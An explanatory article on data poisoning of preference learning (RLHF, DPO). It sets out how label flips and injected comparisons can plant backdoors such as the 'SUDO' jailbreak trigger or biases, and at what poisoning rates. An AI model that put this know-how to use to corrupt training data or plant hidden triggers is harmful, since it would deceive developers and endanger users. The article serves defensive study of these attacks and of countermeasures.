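# How many malicious raters can preference learning tolerate?

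## How do raters' comparisons train a model, and what can a malicious rater change?

Preference learning is a stage of language model training that uses judgements about which of two answers to a prompt is better. A model that has only learned to continue internet text will often ramble when asked a question. Developers want it to answer clearly, in a suitable tone, and to refuse some requests, but nobody has found a way to write these qualities as a rule that a program can check. A person shown two answers, however, can usually say which they prefer. Each such judgement is a comparison, and whoever makes it is a rater. Raters may be paid contractors, users of the product, or other AI systems.

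The best-known way to train on comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher numerical reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes RLHF as the variant that learns its goal from people instead of from a reward function that an engineer wrote in advance. A malicious rater chooses labels to steer the model, and standard training treats those labels the same as honest ones. Researchers call such tampering with training data "poisoning".

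Preference learning is now one of three methods that developers combine after a model's main training, according to Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, last revised in September 2026. The other two are imitation of good example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. The datasets of comparisons have still grown. Lambert puts the standard recipe of 2022 at roughly 100,000 prompts with paired answers, and the recipe of Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, at about a million comparisons.

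### From one comparison to a trained model

Suppose a rater asks whether a herbal supplement is safe to take with blood-pressure medicine. A language model that has already learned the question-and-answer format produces two replies. Reply A warns of an interaction and refers the user to a pharmacist, while reply B calls the supplement harmless. The rater marks A as better. The resulting record contains the prompt, the chosen reply and the rejected reply, but not the reason for the choice.

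The developers next train a reward model on many thousands of such records. It is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer, so that it puts out a single score for an answer where the original would put out text. To get from choices to scores the developers need an assumption about how the two are connected, and the most common one is the Bradley–Terry model. Under this model, the chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, $r_A$ and $r_B$:

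$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If A and B have equal scores, the chance that a rater picks A is 50%. It rises to about 73% if A leads by one point and about 88% if A leads by two. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. The formula allows for disagreement, since about one in eight raters are expected to pick B even when A leads by two points.

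Training adjusts the reward model's parameters until the recorded choices have as high a probability as possible. For one comparison, the loss (the quantity that training drives down) is

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose the reward model already gives A a lead of two points. An honest label for A then produces a loss of 0.13 and barely changes the parameters. A label flip, which swaps the chosen and rejected answers, produces a loss of 2.13. The correction is proportional to the probability that the reward model gave to the outcome that did not occur, which is 0.12 for the honest label and 0.88 for the flipped one. The flipped label's correction is therefore about seven times as large, in the opposite direction. The loss does not discount outliers, so only the honest comparisons counteract flipped labels.

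In RLHF the reward model then takes the raters' place. The main poisoning experiments use an algorithm by the name of proximal policy optimization (PPO). The language model writes answers to a list of prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and PPO changes the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Unchecked, this process drifts towards odd text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The objective is

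$$\text{average reward} - \beta \times \text{distance from the starting model}$$

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

PPO trains the language model only on answers the model writes. A malicious comparison can therefore affect the language model only if it changes the reward model's scores and the language model then writes answers of the kind whose scores changed. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, stress that their attacker can mislabel answers in the reward model's training data but can't label anything during PPO.

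Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced as a simpler alternative, has no reward model and no such cycle. It uses the language model's own probabilities as the score. The score of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

In words, this is how much more likely the answer has become under the model in training, $\pi$, than it was under the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Rafailov and colleagues put this score into the Bradley–Terry loss above and train the language model directly on the comparisons. Each update makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the update is larger when the model currently favours the rejected answer. If a rater flips the label, the same update makes the worse answer more likely. Kaufmann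 and colleagues say an advantage of a separate reward model is that developers can evaluate it on its own. DPO has no separate reward model, so developers can't make this check before training the language model.

### What the attacker controls

Poisoning experiments differ so much in what they allow the attacker to do that their headline percentages are often not comparable.

The most restricted attacker can only change labels. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, assume that the developers choose the pairs of answers in advance and that the attacker can flip at most a fixed number of labels. The attacker might be a crowdworker, pay off other annotators, or compromise users' devices. The number of flips is capped because each of these methods takes money or effort. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on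 Offline RLHF*, study the same restriction for DPO. Such an attacker may still know a great deal. In the strongest setting that Wu and colleagues consider, the attacker knows the entire dataset and the design of the reward model, and can choose which labels to flip from among all the comparisons. A real contractor sees only the pairs they are given to label, and so is closer to another attacker Wu and colleagues consider, who knows and can alter only part of the data.

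A contractor who writes prompts and also labels answers can manipulate more of the training data than one who only labels. Rando and Tramèr base their attacker on a procedure that the AI company Anthropic published in 2022, in which the same person wrote the prompt and ranked the two answers. This person decides what the comparison is about and can hide a secret word in the prompt, although the answers still come from the developers' model. Rando and Tramèr simulated such a person by adding the word to existing conversations in a public Anthropic dataset and flipping the labels, so their attacker could not tailor prompts to the model under attack. They acknowledge that an attack during live data collection might turn out differently.

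Injection goes further, because the attacker adds complete records, writing the prompt, both answers and the label. Rafailov and colleagues note that developers would like to reuse public preference datasets, and an attacker could plausibly add such records to a dataset with many unknown contributors. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) applies injection to systems that generate images from text. It states that the attacker's access to the crowd workforce is an assumption, not a verified fact. The injected pairs look like good data, with clean text and an obvious winner, so the usual quality filters are unlikely to remove them.

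The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) has no privileged access to the training data and can only write prompts and give feedback on the model's answers. Feedback can strengthen or weaken only the answers that appear, so the model must have an appreciable probability of producing the statement that the attacker wants to spread. Where a developer trains on feedback from the public, anyone with an account can try this attack without being hired as an annotator.

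### What the attacker wants

Some attackers want to make a model worse at everything. Earlier work on label flips concerned programs that sort items into categories, and most of it studied this kind of attack, according to Wu and colleagues. Such attacks are also the easiest to notice, because the model's scores on ordinary tests fall.

A bias is more selective. Wu and colleagues distinguish promotion, in which the attacker raises the scores of a chosen set of answers, from demotion, in which the attacker lowers them. A company might want a competitor's product to rank lower, or a malicious actor might want a chatbot to withhold information about vaccines. An attacker can also target a property of the answers, such as their length. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes RankPoison, a 2024 attack in which an annotator flips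 labels so that the model favours longer answers, with little effect on its other behaviour.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a secret trigger is in the prompt. In Rando and Tramèr's experiment, the trigger is the word "SUDO", which is meant to make the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. A tester who does not know the word is unlikely to find the behaviour.

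### Four ways to count one attacker

A phrase such as "1% poisoned" can refer to several quantities. The malicious share is the share of raters who are malicious. The poisoning rate is the share of comparisons that an attacker supplied or altered. Other measures are the poisoning rate within a single topic and the number of bad records.

In the herbal supplement example, suppose that a developer employs 100 raters, who write their own prompts and together supply 20,000 comparisons. The supplement's manufacturer is paying one of them. This rater works fast and supplies 600 comparisons, all about the supplement, and always marks the more flattering answer as better. None of the other 99 raters mentions the product. The developer later expands the project to 1,000 raters and 200,000 comparisons, and still no one else mentions it.

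| Measure | Smaller dataset | Larger dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Share of raters (malicious share) | 1 of 100 = 1% | 1 of 1,000 = 0.1% |
| Share of comparisons (poisoning rate) | 600 of 20,000 = 3% | 600 of 200,000 = 0.3% |
| Share of comparisons on the supplement | 600 of 600 = 100% | 600 of 600 = 100% |
| Absolute number | 600 | 600 |

Which row matters depends on the rater's aim. If the rater wanted to make the model worse in general, 19,400 honest comparisons would counteract the rater's 600. On the supplement, no honest comparisons counteract the rater's, except to the extent that honest comparisons about other medicines teach the reward model to favour cautious answers everywhere. This fits Rando and Tramèr's results, in which a backdoor for one harmful topic took hold at a lower poisoning rate than a backdoor for all topics. When injected records target the model's behaviour as a whole,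 theory suggests that their share of the comparisons matters. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Nika and colleagues in which the number of injected pairs the attacker needs grows linearly with the size of the original dataset.

Rando and Tramèr calculate their poisoning rates as a share of about 42,500 harmlessness comparisons. The Anthropic dataset also contains helpfulness comparisons, which they left out of the preference stages in their main experiments. If a developer trained on both, the same number of bad records would give a lower poisoning rate.

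### Random error and chosen error

Honest raters make mistakes too. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) distinguishes adversarial flips and injections from random noise, which can come from annotation errors and limited expert involvement, among other sources. Attacks and random noise have different effects under the Bradley–Terry model, as a small calculation shows.

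Suppose 80% of honest raters would choose answer A over answer B. If many honest raters label the pair, the fitted score gap is log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. If a tenth of the labels come from careless raters who click at random, the share for A falls to 77% and the gap to 1.21. If that tenth comes instead from malicious raters who always pick B, the share for A falls to 72% and the gap to 0.94. Careless raters can shrink the gap but cannot reverse it as long as some honest raters remain, because random clicks split evenly. Malicious raters reverse it if they supply more than 37.5% of the labels on the pair. If honest raters split 60 to 40, malicious raters need only more than one sixth of the labels.

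The calculation assumes many labels on one pair, but real datasets may have only one label per pair. Training then pools labels across similar prompts, because one set of parameters has to fit them all. A malicious rater can therefore target subjects with few honest labels, which is a further advantage over a careless rater, whose errors are scattered across subjects.

Bad preference labels are hard to find and delete because, as Wu and colleagues argue, there is no correct answer to check them against. A rater may choose reply B by mistake, out of an unusual but sincere taste, or because of a bribe. The record looks the same in each case, so manual screening cannot reliably tell them apart. Wu and colleagues also consider that even a drop of more than 10 percentage points in the reward model's accuracy need not make the data look suspect, since developers can attribute it to ordinary disagreement.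 Rando and Tramèr point out that safety data is supposed to contain harmful prompts and answers, so their presence does not prove that anyone tampered with the data.

Rando and Tramèr suggest that RLHF may also be resilient to poisoning because it has to work with raters who often disagree, but they did not test this hypothesis separately. The calculation above gives some reason to doubt it, at least when the flips all point the same way, because closely contested pairs take the fewest malicious labels to reverse. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* reviews earlier methods for fixed datasets, most of which address random noise. Success against random errors is weak evidence that a method can handle deliberate ones.

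## How few chosen label flips does it take to change a learned reward?

The 80–20 and 60–40 splits in the last calculation follow one rule. Suppose that a share $p$ of honest raters prefers answer A to answer B, and that a share $e$ of all raters is malicious and always votes for B. Honest raters then cast $1-e$ of the votes, and A receives $p(1-e)$ of the total. A keeps its majority only while

$$p(1-e) > \frac{1}{2}, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad e < 1-\frac{1}{2p}.$$

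A reward model fitted to this pair alone gives the higher score to whichever answer has the majority, so the learned preference reverses at the same threshold.

| Honest raters who prefer A | A's lead in fitted score | Malicious share that ends A's majority | Share of honest labels to flip for the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 1.66 | about 40% | 34% |
| 55% | 0.20 | about 9% | 5% |
| 51% | 0.04 | about 2% | 1% |

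The last column is for an attacker who can alter labels other people have already given. This attacker needs to change only a fraction $p-\frac12$ of them, because every flip turns a vote for A into a vote for B. By contrast, a malicious rater who replaces an honest rater changes the vote only if the honest rater would have chosen A.

Careless clicking, as the previous section showed, shrinks a preference without reversing it. Raters who mark the wrong answer by accident with probability $q$ have the same effect as long as $q$ is below 50%, since A's share of the votes becomes

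$$\frac12 + \left(p-\frac12\right)(1-2q).$$

With many votes, an error rate of 40% would cut an 84% majority for A to about 57%, and A would still win. With only three votes on a pair that splits 51–49, B wins by chance nearly half the time.

Wu and colleagues recommend collecting many labels per query and taking the majority vote. This helps only if the answer most honest raters prefer, A, still gets more than half of all votes. If honest raters split 84–16 for A and 10% of raters maliciously vote for B, a single label favours A about 76% of the time, and a majority of five labels favours A 90% of the time. If honest raters split 55–45, the same 10% leaves A with 49.5% of the votes, and collecting more labels makes B more likely to win.

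### Near-ties on a public leaderboard

On the website Chatbot Arena, users write a prompt, read answers from two language models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, with one score per language model. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested how much such rankings depend on individual votes. The method estimates how far each vote moves the gap between two models' scores, removes the most influential votes and refits the scores. The refit confirms every reported reversal, although the method can miss others. Removing two votes, about 0.003% of the total, moved first place on Chatbot Arena from one preview version of GPT-4 to another.

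This experiment removed votes instead of flipping them, and nobody attacked the data. A flip is at least as strong as a removal, because it takes a vote from one side and gives one to the other. Between two evenly matched models, it shifts the balance twice as far. For adding votes, Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Min and colleagues needed a few hundred extra votes to change the top of the Chatbot Arena ranking.

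Two votes were enough because the leading models had almost equal scores, and Huang and colleagues find that sensitivity depends on how close the scores are. Most of the ranking platforms they examined were similarly fragile. The MT-bench ranking was notably harder to change, probably, they think, because the benchmark uses expert raters and carefully written prompts. Replacing people with AI judges did not make rankings systematically more or less sensitive.

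A leaderboard shows a ranking, so a tiny change in score can visibly change the result. In RLHF the size of the gap also matters, and a reward model that slightly prefers the worse of two nearly equal answers does little harm. An attacker who wants a dangerous answer to win usually has to overcome a large honest majority. If honest raters split 84–16 on a pair, that would take flipping a third or more of its labels. Published attacks need far fewer flips because a reward model does not learn each pair separately.

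### Which flips move the fit furthest

A reward model has to score answers it has never seen, so it relies on features, which are numbers that a language model computes to represent a prompt and an answer. In the simplest design the score is a weighted sum of the features, and training adjusts only the weights. What a comparison can teach such a model depends on the difference between the features of the two answers,

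$$v = \psi(\text{chosen answer}) - \psi(\text{rejected answer}),$$

where $\psi$ stands for the list of features. If the two answers are nearly identical, $v$ is close to zero and the label hardly matters. If they differ greatly, the label pulls hard on the weights.

The effect of a flip also depends on how many comparisons share the same feature difference. If honest raters split evenly on $n$ such comparisons, one flip moves the fitted lead by roughly $4/n$ points, which is 0.004 points for 1,000 comparisons and 0.4 points for ten. If honest raters have labeled no such comparisons, a single malicious label decides which answer scores higher.

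For a simplified form of DPO, Yang and colleagues proved that the pull of a flip has a fixed size. Their result covers log-linear models, in which the probability of an answer depends on a weighted sum of fixed features. The relevant quantity is the gradient, the vector of slopes of the loss with respect to the weights, which training follows downhill. If the current model gives probability $q$ to the recorded choice, the gradient from that comparison is

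$$-\beta(1-q)\,v,$$

where $\beta$ is the penalty strength from the DPO score. After a flip, the same comparison contributes $\beta q\,v$. The change is

$$\beta q\,v + \beta(1-q)\,v = \beta v,$$

and $q$ has dropped out. In the earlier example the honest label exerted a pull of 0.12 and the flipped label a pull of 0.88 in the opposite direction, which makes a total change of 1. If the model had been undecided, the pulls would have been 0.5 and 0.5, with the same total.

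An attacker who knows the features can therefore calculate, before training starts, how each possible flip would change the gradient, and rank the comparisons by that effect. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* scores each comparison's impact by the length of the shift, $\beta\lVert v\rVert$. The score is the same whichever answer the label favours, so a defender can also compute it on data that may already contain flips. The paper proposes trimming the comparisons with the highest scores. The score is an incomplete guide to damage because it leaves out how many honest comparisons pull in the same direction.

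Yang and colleagues use the fixed shift to bound the number of flips that an attacker needs. Training settles where the gradients of all the comparisons and the penalty term add up to zero. Suppose the attacker wants it to settle on a particular set of weights, and let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient that the clean data would produce there. The shifts from the flipped comparisons must then add up to $-g^\dagger$. Yang and colleagues scale the features so that no shift is longer than $2\beta$, which gives

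$$\text{number of flips} \ge \frac{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert}{2\beta}.$$

The attacker may be unable to reach this minimum, because they can flip only the comparisons that exist, and those flips may shift the reward in the wrong direction. Deciding whether some combination of flips works is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case.

A varied dataset also limits the attacker. If 100 shifts of length 1 all point the same way, their sum has length 100, but if they are all at right angles to one another, it has length 10. Yang and colleagues use this to build a test that can rule out every attack with a given number of flips. When no two shifts have a cosine similarity above 0.1, for example, 100 flips can produce a combined shift of at most about 33. A dataset that fails the test may still resist every such attack.

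Yang and colleagues tested their algorithms on subsets of Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset. They chose a set of flips, calculated which weights those flips would produce, and checked whether the algorithms could find the set again. With 7 planted flips among 50 comparisons, both algorithms recovered all of them in under a second. The retrained model ended up about 19 times as far from the cleanly trained model as from the target. The researchers chose the 14% flip rate themselves, so it does not indicate how many flips a harmful change would need. The shift is also fixed only in the simplified setting. In a neural network whose features change during training, it depends on the current parameters, so a ranking made in advance is only approximate.

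### What optimised attacks have achieved

Wu and colleagues ran the most direct test of chosen flips. They trained a reward model built from LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on the harmlessness labels in PKU-SafeRLHF-30k, a public set of about 30,000 comparisons. The attacker knew the whole dataset. A promotion attack tried to raise the score of the answer that a cleanly trained reward model scored lowest, and a demotion attack tried to lower the score of the answer it scored highest. They measured success by how often the target outscored other answers after promotion, or scored below them after demotion.

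When 0.3% of the labels were flipped, or about 90 comparisons, the attack succeeded 100% of the time in both directions, with minimal loss of accuracy on ordinary test comparisons. Wu and colleagues then trained a language model against poisoned reward models, this time with a randomly chosen target answer. Without an attack, the language model chose that answer less than 1% of the time.

| Experiment | Attacker's goal | Labels flipped | Result |
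|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, LLaMA-7B reward model | Raise or lower one answer | 0.3% | 100% success |
| Wu and colleagues, language model after RLHF | Make the model choose one answer | 1% / 5% | 93% / 99% |
| Wu and colleagues, product recommendations | Raise one item | 1% / 5% | 60–70% / 100% |
| Wu and colleagues, simulated Hopper robot | Raise one movement | 5% / 10% | over 60% / about 90% |
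| Wu and colleagues, simulated Reacher and Walker robots | Raise one movement | 10% | just over 50% |

The spread between the rows matters as much as the 0.3%. Wu and colleagues attribute the low figure for language models to the dataset, which has a limited set of prompts and responses and repeats many answers across comparisons. A few dozen flips can therefore affect much of the evidence about the target and others like it. The poisoning rate was 0.3% overall but probably very high among the few comparisons relevant to the target. A dataset with more varied prompts might be harder to attack. The language model experiment was also run only once, because of its cost, while the others were run five times.

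An attacker with less information would do somewhat worse. In the simulated control tasks, Wu and colleagues let the attacker see and alter only part of the data, and success fell relatively slowly as that part shrank. In the robot simulations, it made almost no difference if the attacker didn't know the reward model's design. They did not report these tests for the language model, so it is uncertain how close a hired rater could get to 100%.

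Changing a general tendency of the model takes more flips than promoting one answer. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) started with a version of RankPoison, the attack described earlier that makes a model favour longer answers. This version flips 5% of the labels, and they studied how many of those flips an attacker could do without.

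Their answer depends on the number of features. Suppose a reward model has $n$ fixed features and the dataset has $N$ comparisons. Let $\Phi$ be the table whose $N$ columns are the feature differences, and let $\delta$ list the changes that an attack makes to the labels. The fitted weights depend on the attack only through $\Phi\delta$, which has just $n$ entries. When $N$ is much larger than $n$, many different sets of flips produce exactly the same reward model, and the attacker can pick the cheapest. Kusaka and colleagues find it with linear programming, a standard method for minimising a cost under linear constraints. They also prove that the cost is at least

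$$\frac{\lVert P\delta\rVert_2^2}{\lVert P\delta\rVert_\infty},$$

where $P\delta$ is the part of the label changes that the fit registers. The numerator is the sum of its squared entries and the denominator is its largest entry. If the fit registers a change of 0.5 on each of 1,000 comparisons and nothing elsewhere, the bound is 500 flips. On synthetic data the lower bound and an approximate upper limit were within a factor of three or four of each other.

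Kusaka and colleagues then applied the method to Phi-3.5-mini, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B, all trained with DPO. On PKU-SafeRLHF, with about 74,000 comparisons, the method reduced the number of flips by 8% to 13%. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of about 161,000 comparisons, it reduced them by 20% to 30%, which lowered the poisoning rate from 5% to between 3.5% and 4%. The method did not reduce the number of flips on the third dataset, which had fewer training comparisons than the models had features.

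The attack with fewer flips was also weaker on HH-RLHF. It made Phi-3.5-mini's answers 27% longer than normal, compared with 55% for the original attack. For Llama 2 13B, the increase fell from 163% to 127%. In theory, both attacks produce the same reward model, but only if the features stay fixed and the attacker can set label probabilities freely. Real labels are either flipped or not, and DPO retrains the whole network. The attack did reduce the number of flips, but only modestly, and changing the length of answers in general still took thousands.

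It is less clear whether a more capable reward model is harder to attack. With fixed features, Kusaka and colleagues prove that adding features never reduces the number of flips needed to reach a given target. If the features can change during training, far fewer flips could be enough, although they regard their worst-case figure as too pessimistic for real training. Wu and colleagues found that an attack on a simple linear reward model for product recommendations needed 10% flipped labels to fully succeed, while an attack on a small neural network needed 5%. The results are compatible, since only the neural network could change its features to fit the flipped labels.

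### Attackers who can only add comparisons

An attacker who cannot change existing labels has to outvote them. Suppose 100 honest raters all chose A over B. Flipping 50 of their labels produces a tie, and so does adding 100 new votes for B. To make B's learned reward two points higher than A's, the attacker must flip 88 labels or add about 740 votes. Adding takes so many more votes because the honest votes all remain, and each new vote changes the reward less as the model comes to favor B.

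*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) analyses this attacker mathematically. The attacker wants the trained model to match a chosen target across all prompts, knows everything about the training set-up, and can construct a pair of answers with any feature difference. For both RLHF and DPO, the paper calculates a number of added comparisons that is enough for the attack to succeed. In general, this number grows in proportion to the size of the clean dataset, but the attacker may need to add nothing if the clean data already favour the target.

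Nika and colleagues do not prove the linear requirement that Yang and colleagues attribute to them. A sufficient number is an upper bound, and a cleverer attack might need fewer. Their lower bound, which they prove for DPO, is

$$2\left\lceil \frac{\lambda}{2\xi}\Big(\text{distance to target} - \text{tolerance}\Big)^2 \right\rceil - \bar n,$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty on the weights, $\xi$ is a constant of about 0.28 and $\bar n$ is the number of clean comparisons. The clean comparisons are subtracted, so the bound falls as the dataset grows. With $\lambda = 1$, a distance of 10 and no tolerance, it is 360 minus $\bar n$, which rules out nothing once there are 360 clean comparisons. Nika and colleagues acknowledge that the bound becomes vacuous in such cases, and they argue that a typical attacker's target is far from the starting model.

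Linear growth is still plausible for an attacker who wants to change the whole model. The clean data's gradient at the target is a sum over all comparisons, so doubling a dataset with the same mix of prompts roughly doubles the gradient that the attacker must cancel. The same reasoning applies to flips, because the lower bound by Yang and colleagues contains that sum. For a fixed target of this kind, the attacker needs fewer flips than added comparisons by a constant factor, but both numbers grow with the dataset. An attacker with a narrow target, like the rater in the herbal supplement example, can avoid this growth.

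Nika and colleagues' results also suggest that DPO stays closer to the starting model than RLHF does when the attacker's target is far away. But this comparison relies on the same lower bound, so it is informative only when the clean dataset is small or the target is very distant.

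## What share of poisoned comparisons plants a backdoor or a bias in the trained model?

A narrow target helps an attacker most when planting a backdoor, because the trigger can be a word that no honest rater would put in a prompt. In a 2023 experiment, Rando and Tramèr found that poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons was enough to corrupt a reward model, but corrupting the language model trained with it took about 5%.

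### The reward model breaks at 0.5%

Rando and Tramèr used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta. They first trained each model to imitate the chosen answers in Anthropic's dataset, then trained a copy of it as a reward model on the roughly 42,500 harmlessness comparisons. To simulate the attacker, they added the trigger "SUDO" to a random selection of these comparisons and flipped their labels.

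They tested each reward model on about 2,200 held-out comparisons, once in the original form and once with "SUDO" added to every prompt. Accuracy here is the share of comparisons in which the answer that the human rater found less harmful gets the higher score. These are the results for the 7B model:

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned comparisons | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
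|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | about 425 | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 3% | about 1,280 | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 4% | about 1,700 | 74.0% | 30.4% |
| 5% | about 2,130 | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1% | 27.2% |

(One line of the paper gives the lowest rate as 0.05%, but 212 of 42,500 comparisons is 0.5%.)

Random guessing would score 50%, so at a poisoning rate of 0.5% the reward model already ranks the harmful answer higher more often than not when the trigger is present. A model that exactly reversed its ordinary judgements would score about 26%. The reversal is therefore partial at 0.5% and almost complete at 5%, and further poisoning adds little. Accuracy without the trigger hardly changes, so a developer who checks the reward model on ordinary test data would notice nothing wrong. The 13B reward model gave similar results, with 45.1% accuracy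 on triggered inputs at a rate of 0.5% and 28.7% at 5%.

Rando and Tramèr tried six other trigger strings, including a single dollar sign, and all worked about as well. Choosing the comparisons carefully did not help the attack much. They tried poisoning only the comparisons in which a clean reward model scored the two answers furthest apart. Accuracy with the trigger was then 49.1% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, a weaker attack than poisoning random comparisons, and 29.0% at 3%, a stronger one.

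So few comparisons are enough because a poisoning rate of 0.5% across the dataset is a rate of 100% among prompts that contain "SUDO", where no honest label contradicts them. The reward model can keep everything it learned from the other 99.5% of the data and add one exception. The honest comparisons still have an indirect effect, since they teach a general preference for harmless answers that the exception has to override. This is probably why 212 comparisons only partly reverse the preference.

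### PPO raises the threshold to about 5%

Rando and Tramèr next trained the 7B and 13B language models with PPO, using a 7B reward model for both. They reused the prompts from the reward model's training data, so some PPO prompts contained the trigger. They then had each trained model answer 224 test prompts with and without "SUDO". They scored the answers with a clean reward model, after removing the trigger from the prompts so that any difference in score came from the answers.

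The backdoor appeared in both language models at a poisoning rate of 5% and became stronger at 10%. The printed samples show a sharp change between 4% and 5%. When asked, with the trigger in the prompt, whether it would be best to run over a person who won't move out of the way of a car, the 13B model trained at a 4% poisoning rate did not agree, but the one trained at 5% did.

The average score on prompts without the trigger held steady at every poisoning rate, so Rando and Tramèr expect the attack to be hard to detect. The samples give some reason to doubt this. At a 10% poisoning rate, both models reply to several harmful prompts without the trigger with only an ellipsis, which is harmless but would probably seem strange to a human tester. Rando and Tramèr acknowledge that their training process was brittle and sometimes produced poor text.

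PPO is harder to corrupt than the reward model because the attacker now contributes only the trigger in some of the prompts. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, 199 of every 200 prompts have no trigger and train the language model to give harmless answers. Since the same parameters produce every answer, this tendency carries over to prompts with the trigger. The language model also writes harmful answers less often as training proceeds, so the reward model has fewer of them to reward.

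The size of the reward matters too, and an accuracy figure doesn't show it. The PPO objective has an exact solution. For a choice between a harmful and a harmless answer to the same prompt, the solution is

$$\frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{harmless})} = (\text{odds in the starting model}) \times e^{\Delta/\beta},$$

where $\Delta$ is the harmful answer's lead in reward and $\beta$ is the penalty strength. Suppose that the starting model gives the harmful answer 20% of the time and that $\beta$ is 1. If the corrupted reward model gives the harmful answer a lead of 0.2, its probability rises only to about 23%. If the lead is 3, the probability rises to about 83%. Both leads count equally as errors in the accuracy test. Rando and Tramèr found that the reward model preferred harmful answers by wider margins as the poisoning rate rose, so a reward model poisoned at 5% gives PPO much more to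 work with than one poisoned at 0.5%. Real training stops well before the exact solution and doesn't treat each prompt separately, so the formula explains the direction of the effect but not the 5% threshold.

More training lowered the threshold somewhat. With two passes through the data (epochs) instead of one, the attack on the 7B model succeeded at a poisoning rate of 3%, although the backdoor was weaker than at 5% with one epoch. The language model was trained on about 2,550 prompts with the trigger in two epochs at 3%, compared with about 2,130 in one epoch at 5%. Because the backdoor was weaker despite the larger number of these prompts, Rando and Tramèr suggest that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of prompts with the trigger.

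Targeting a single topic also lowered the threshold. Poisoning only the most harmful conversations about murder was enough at a rate of 3% with one epoch. The resulting backdoor worked well on prompts about murder but did not generalise much to other harmful topics.

PPO makes the backdoor harder to plant, but it also spreads the backdoor to new prompts and topics. When Rando and Tramèr trained 7B models on the same poisoned data by imitation alone, at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, the models did not learn to obey the trigger on new prompts and topics. The models trained with PPO did, which they attribute to PPO's ability to generalise from the reward model's judgements.

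### Would the attack work on a more careful developer?

Rando and Tramèr consider a 5% poisoning rate probably impractical for an attacker. They also make three assumptions that favour the attacker, all of which hold in the procedure Anthropic published in 2022.

They assume that developers use the same prompts for the reward model and for PPO. If the PPO prompts come from elsewhere, the language model never sees the trigger during PPO and is never rewarded for obeying it. The reward model would still be corrupt, but PPO wouldn't pass the corruption on to the language model. Mixing in other prompts would have a similar but weaker effect. If a developer added 200,000 clean prompts to the 42,500 in the experiment, the share with the trigger would fall from 5% to 0.9%. Rando and Tramèr did add Anthropic's helpfulness conversations in one run, but at a poisoning rate of 3%, where the attack had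 already failed without them, so the run doesn't show how much dilution a successful attack would survive. The protection is also weaker if a developer collects the other prompts from users of a public chatbot, because the attacker can put the trigger there as well.

Their attack also needs the same person to write the prompt and label the answers. Rando and Tramèr mention in a footnote that a developer could split the two jobs, and that Anthropic did not explore this because one person per prompt gave good results. Splitting them would greatly weaken the attack. Suppose 5% of raters are malicious, they write 5% of the prompts, and the developer gives each prompt to a second rater picked at random. A prompt with the trigger then gets a malicious label only if the second rater is also malicious, which happens 5% of the time, so the poisoning rate falls from 5% to 0.25%. More importantly, malicious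 labels now make up only 5% of the comparisons that contain the trigger, instead of 100%, and the other 95% train the reward model to ignore the trigger.

Finally, they assume that nobody checks the data. More than 2,000 prompts that end in the same odd word would stand out in a simple word count. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) makes this criticism of "SUDO" and similar triggers. Rewriting the prompts would also remove such a word. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026), three language models paraphrased poisoned test questions. This removed a trigger made of rare tokens from every question, but a trigger based on a topic survived in more than 99% of them.

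An attacker can respond by choosing an ordinary word or topic as the trigger, but then honest raters will also label prompts that contain it. Wang and colleagues tested RankPoison, their attack that makes a model's answers longer, with questions that begin with "How" as the trigger. They flipped 5% of all comparisons, every one of them on a "How" question, and then trained LLaMA-7B with PPO. "How" questions made up less than a quarter of the data, so more than a fifth of the comparisons on them were malicious.

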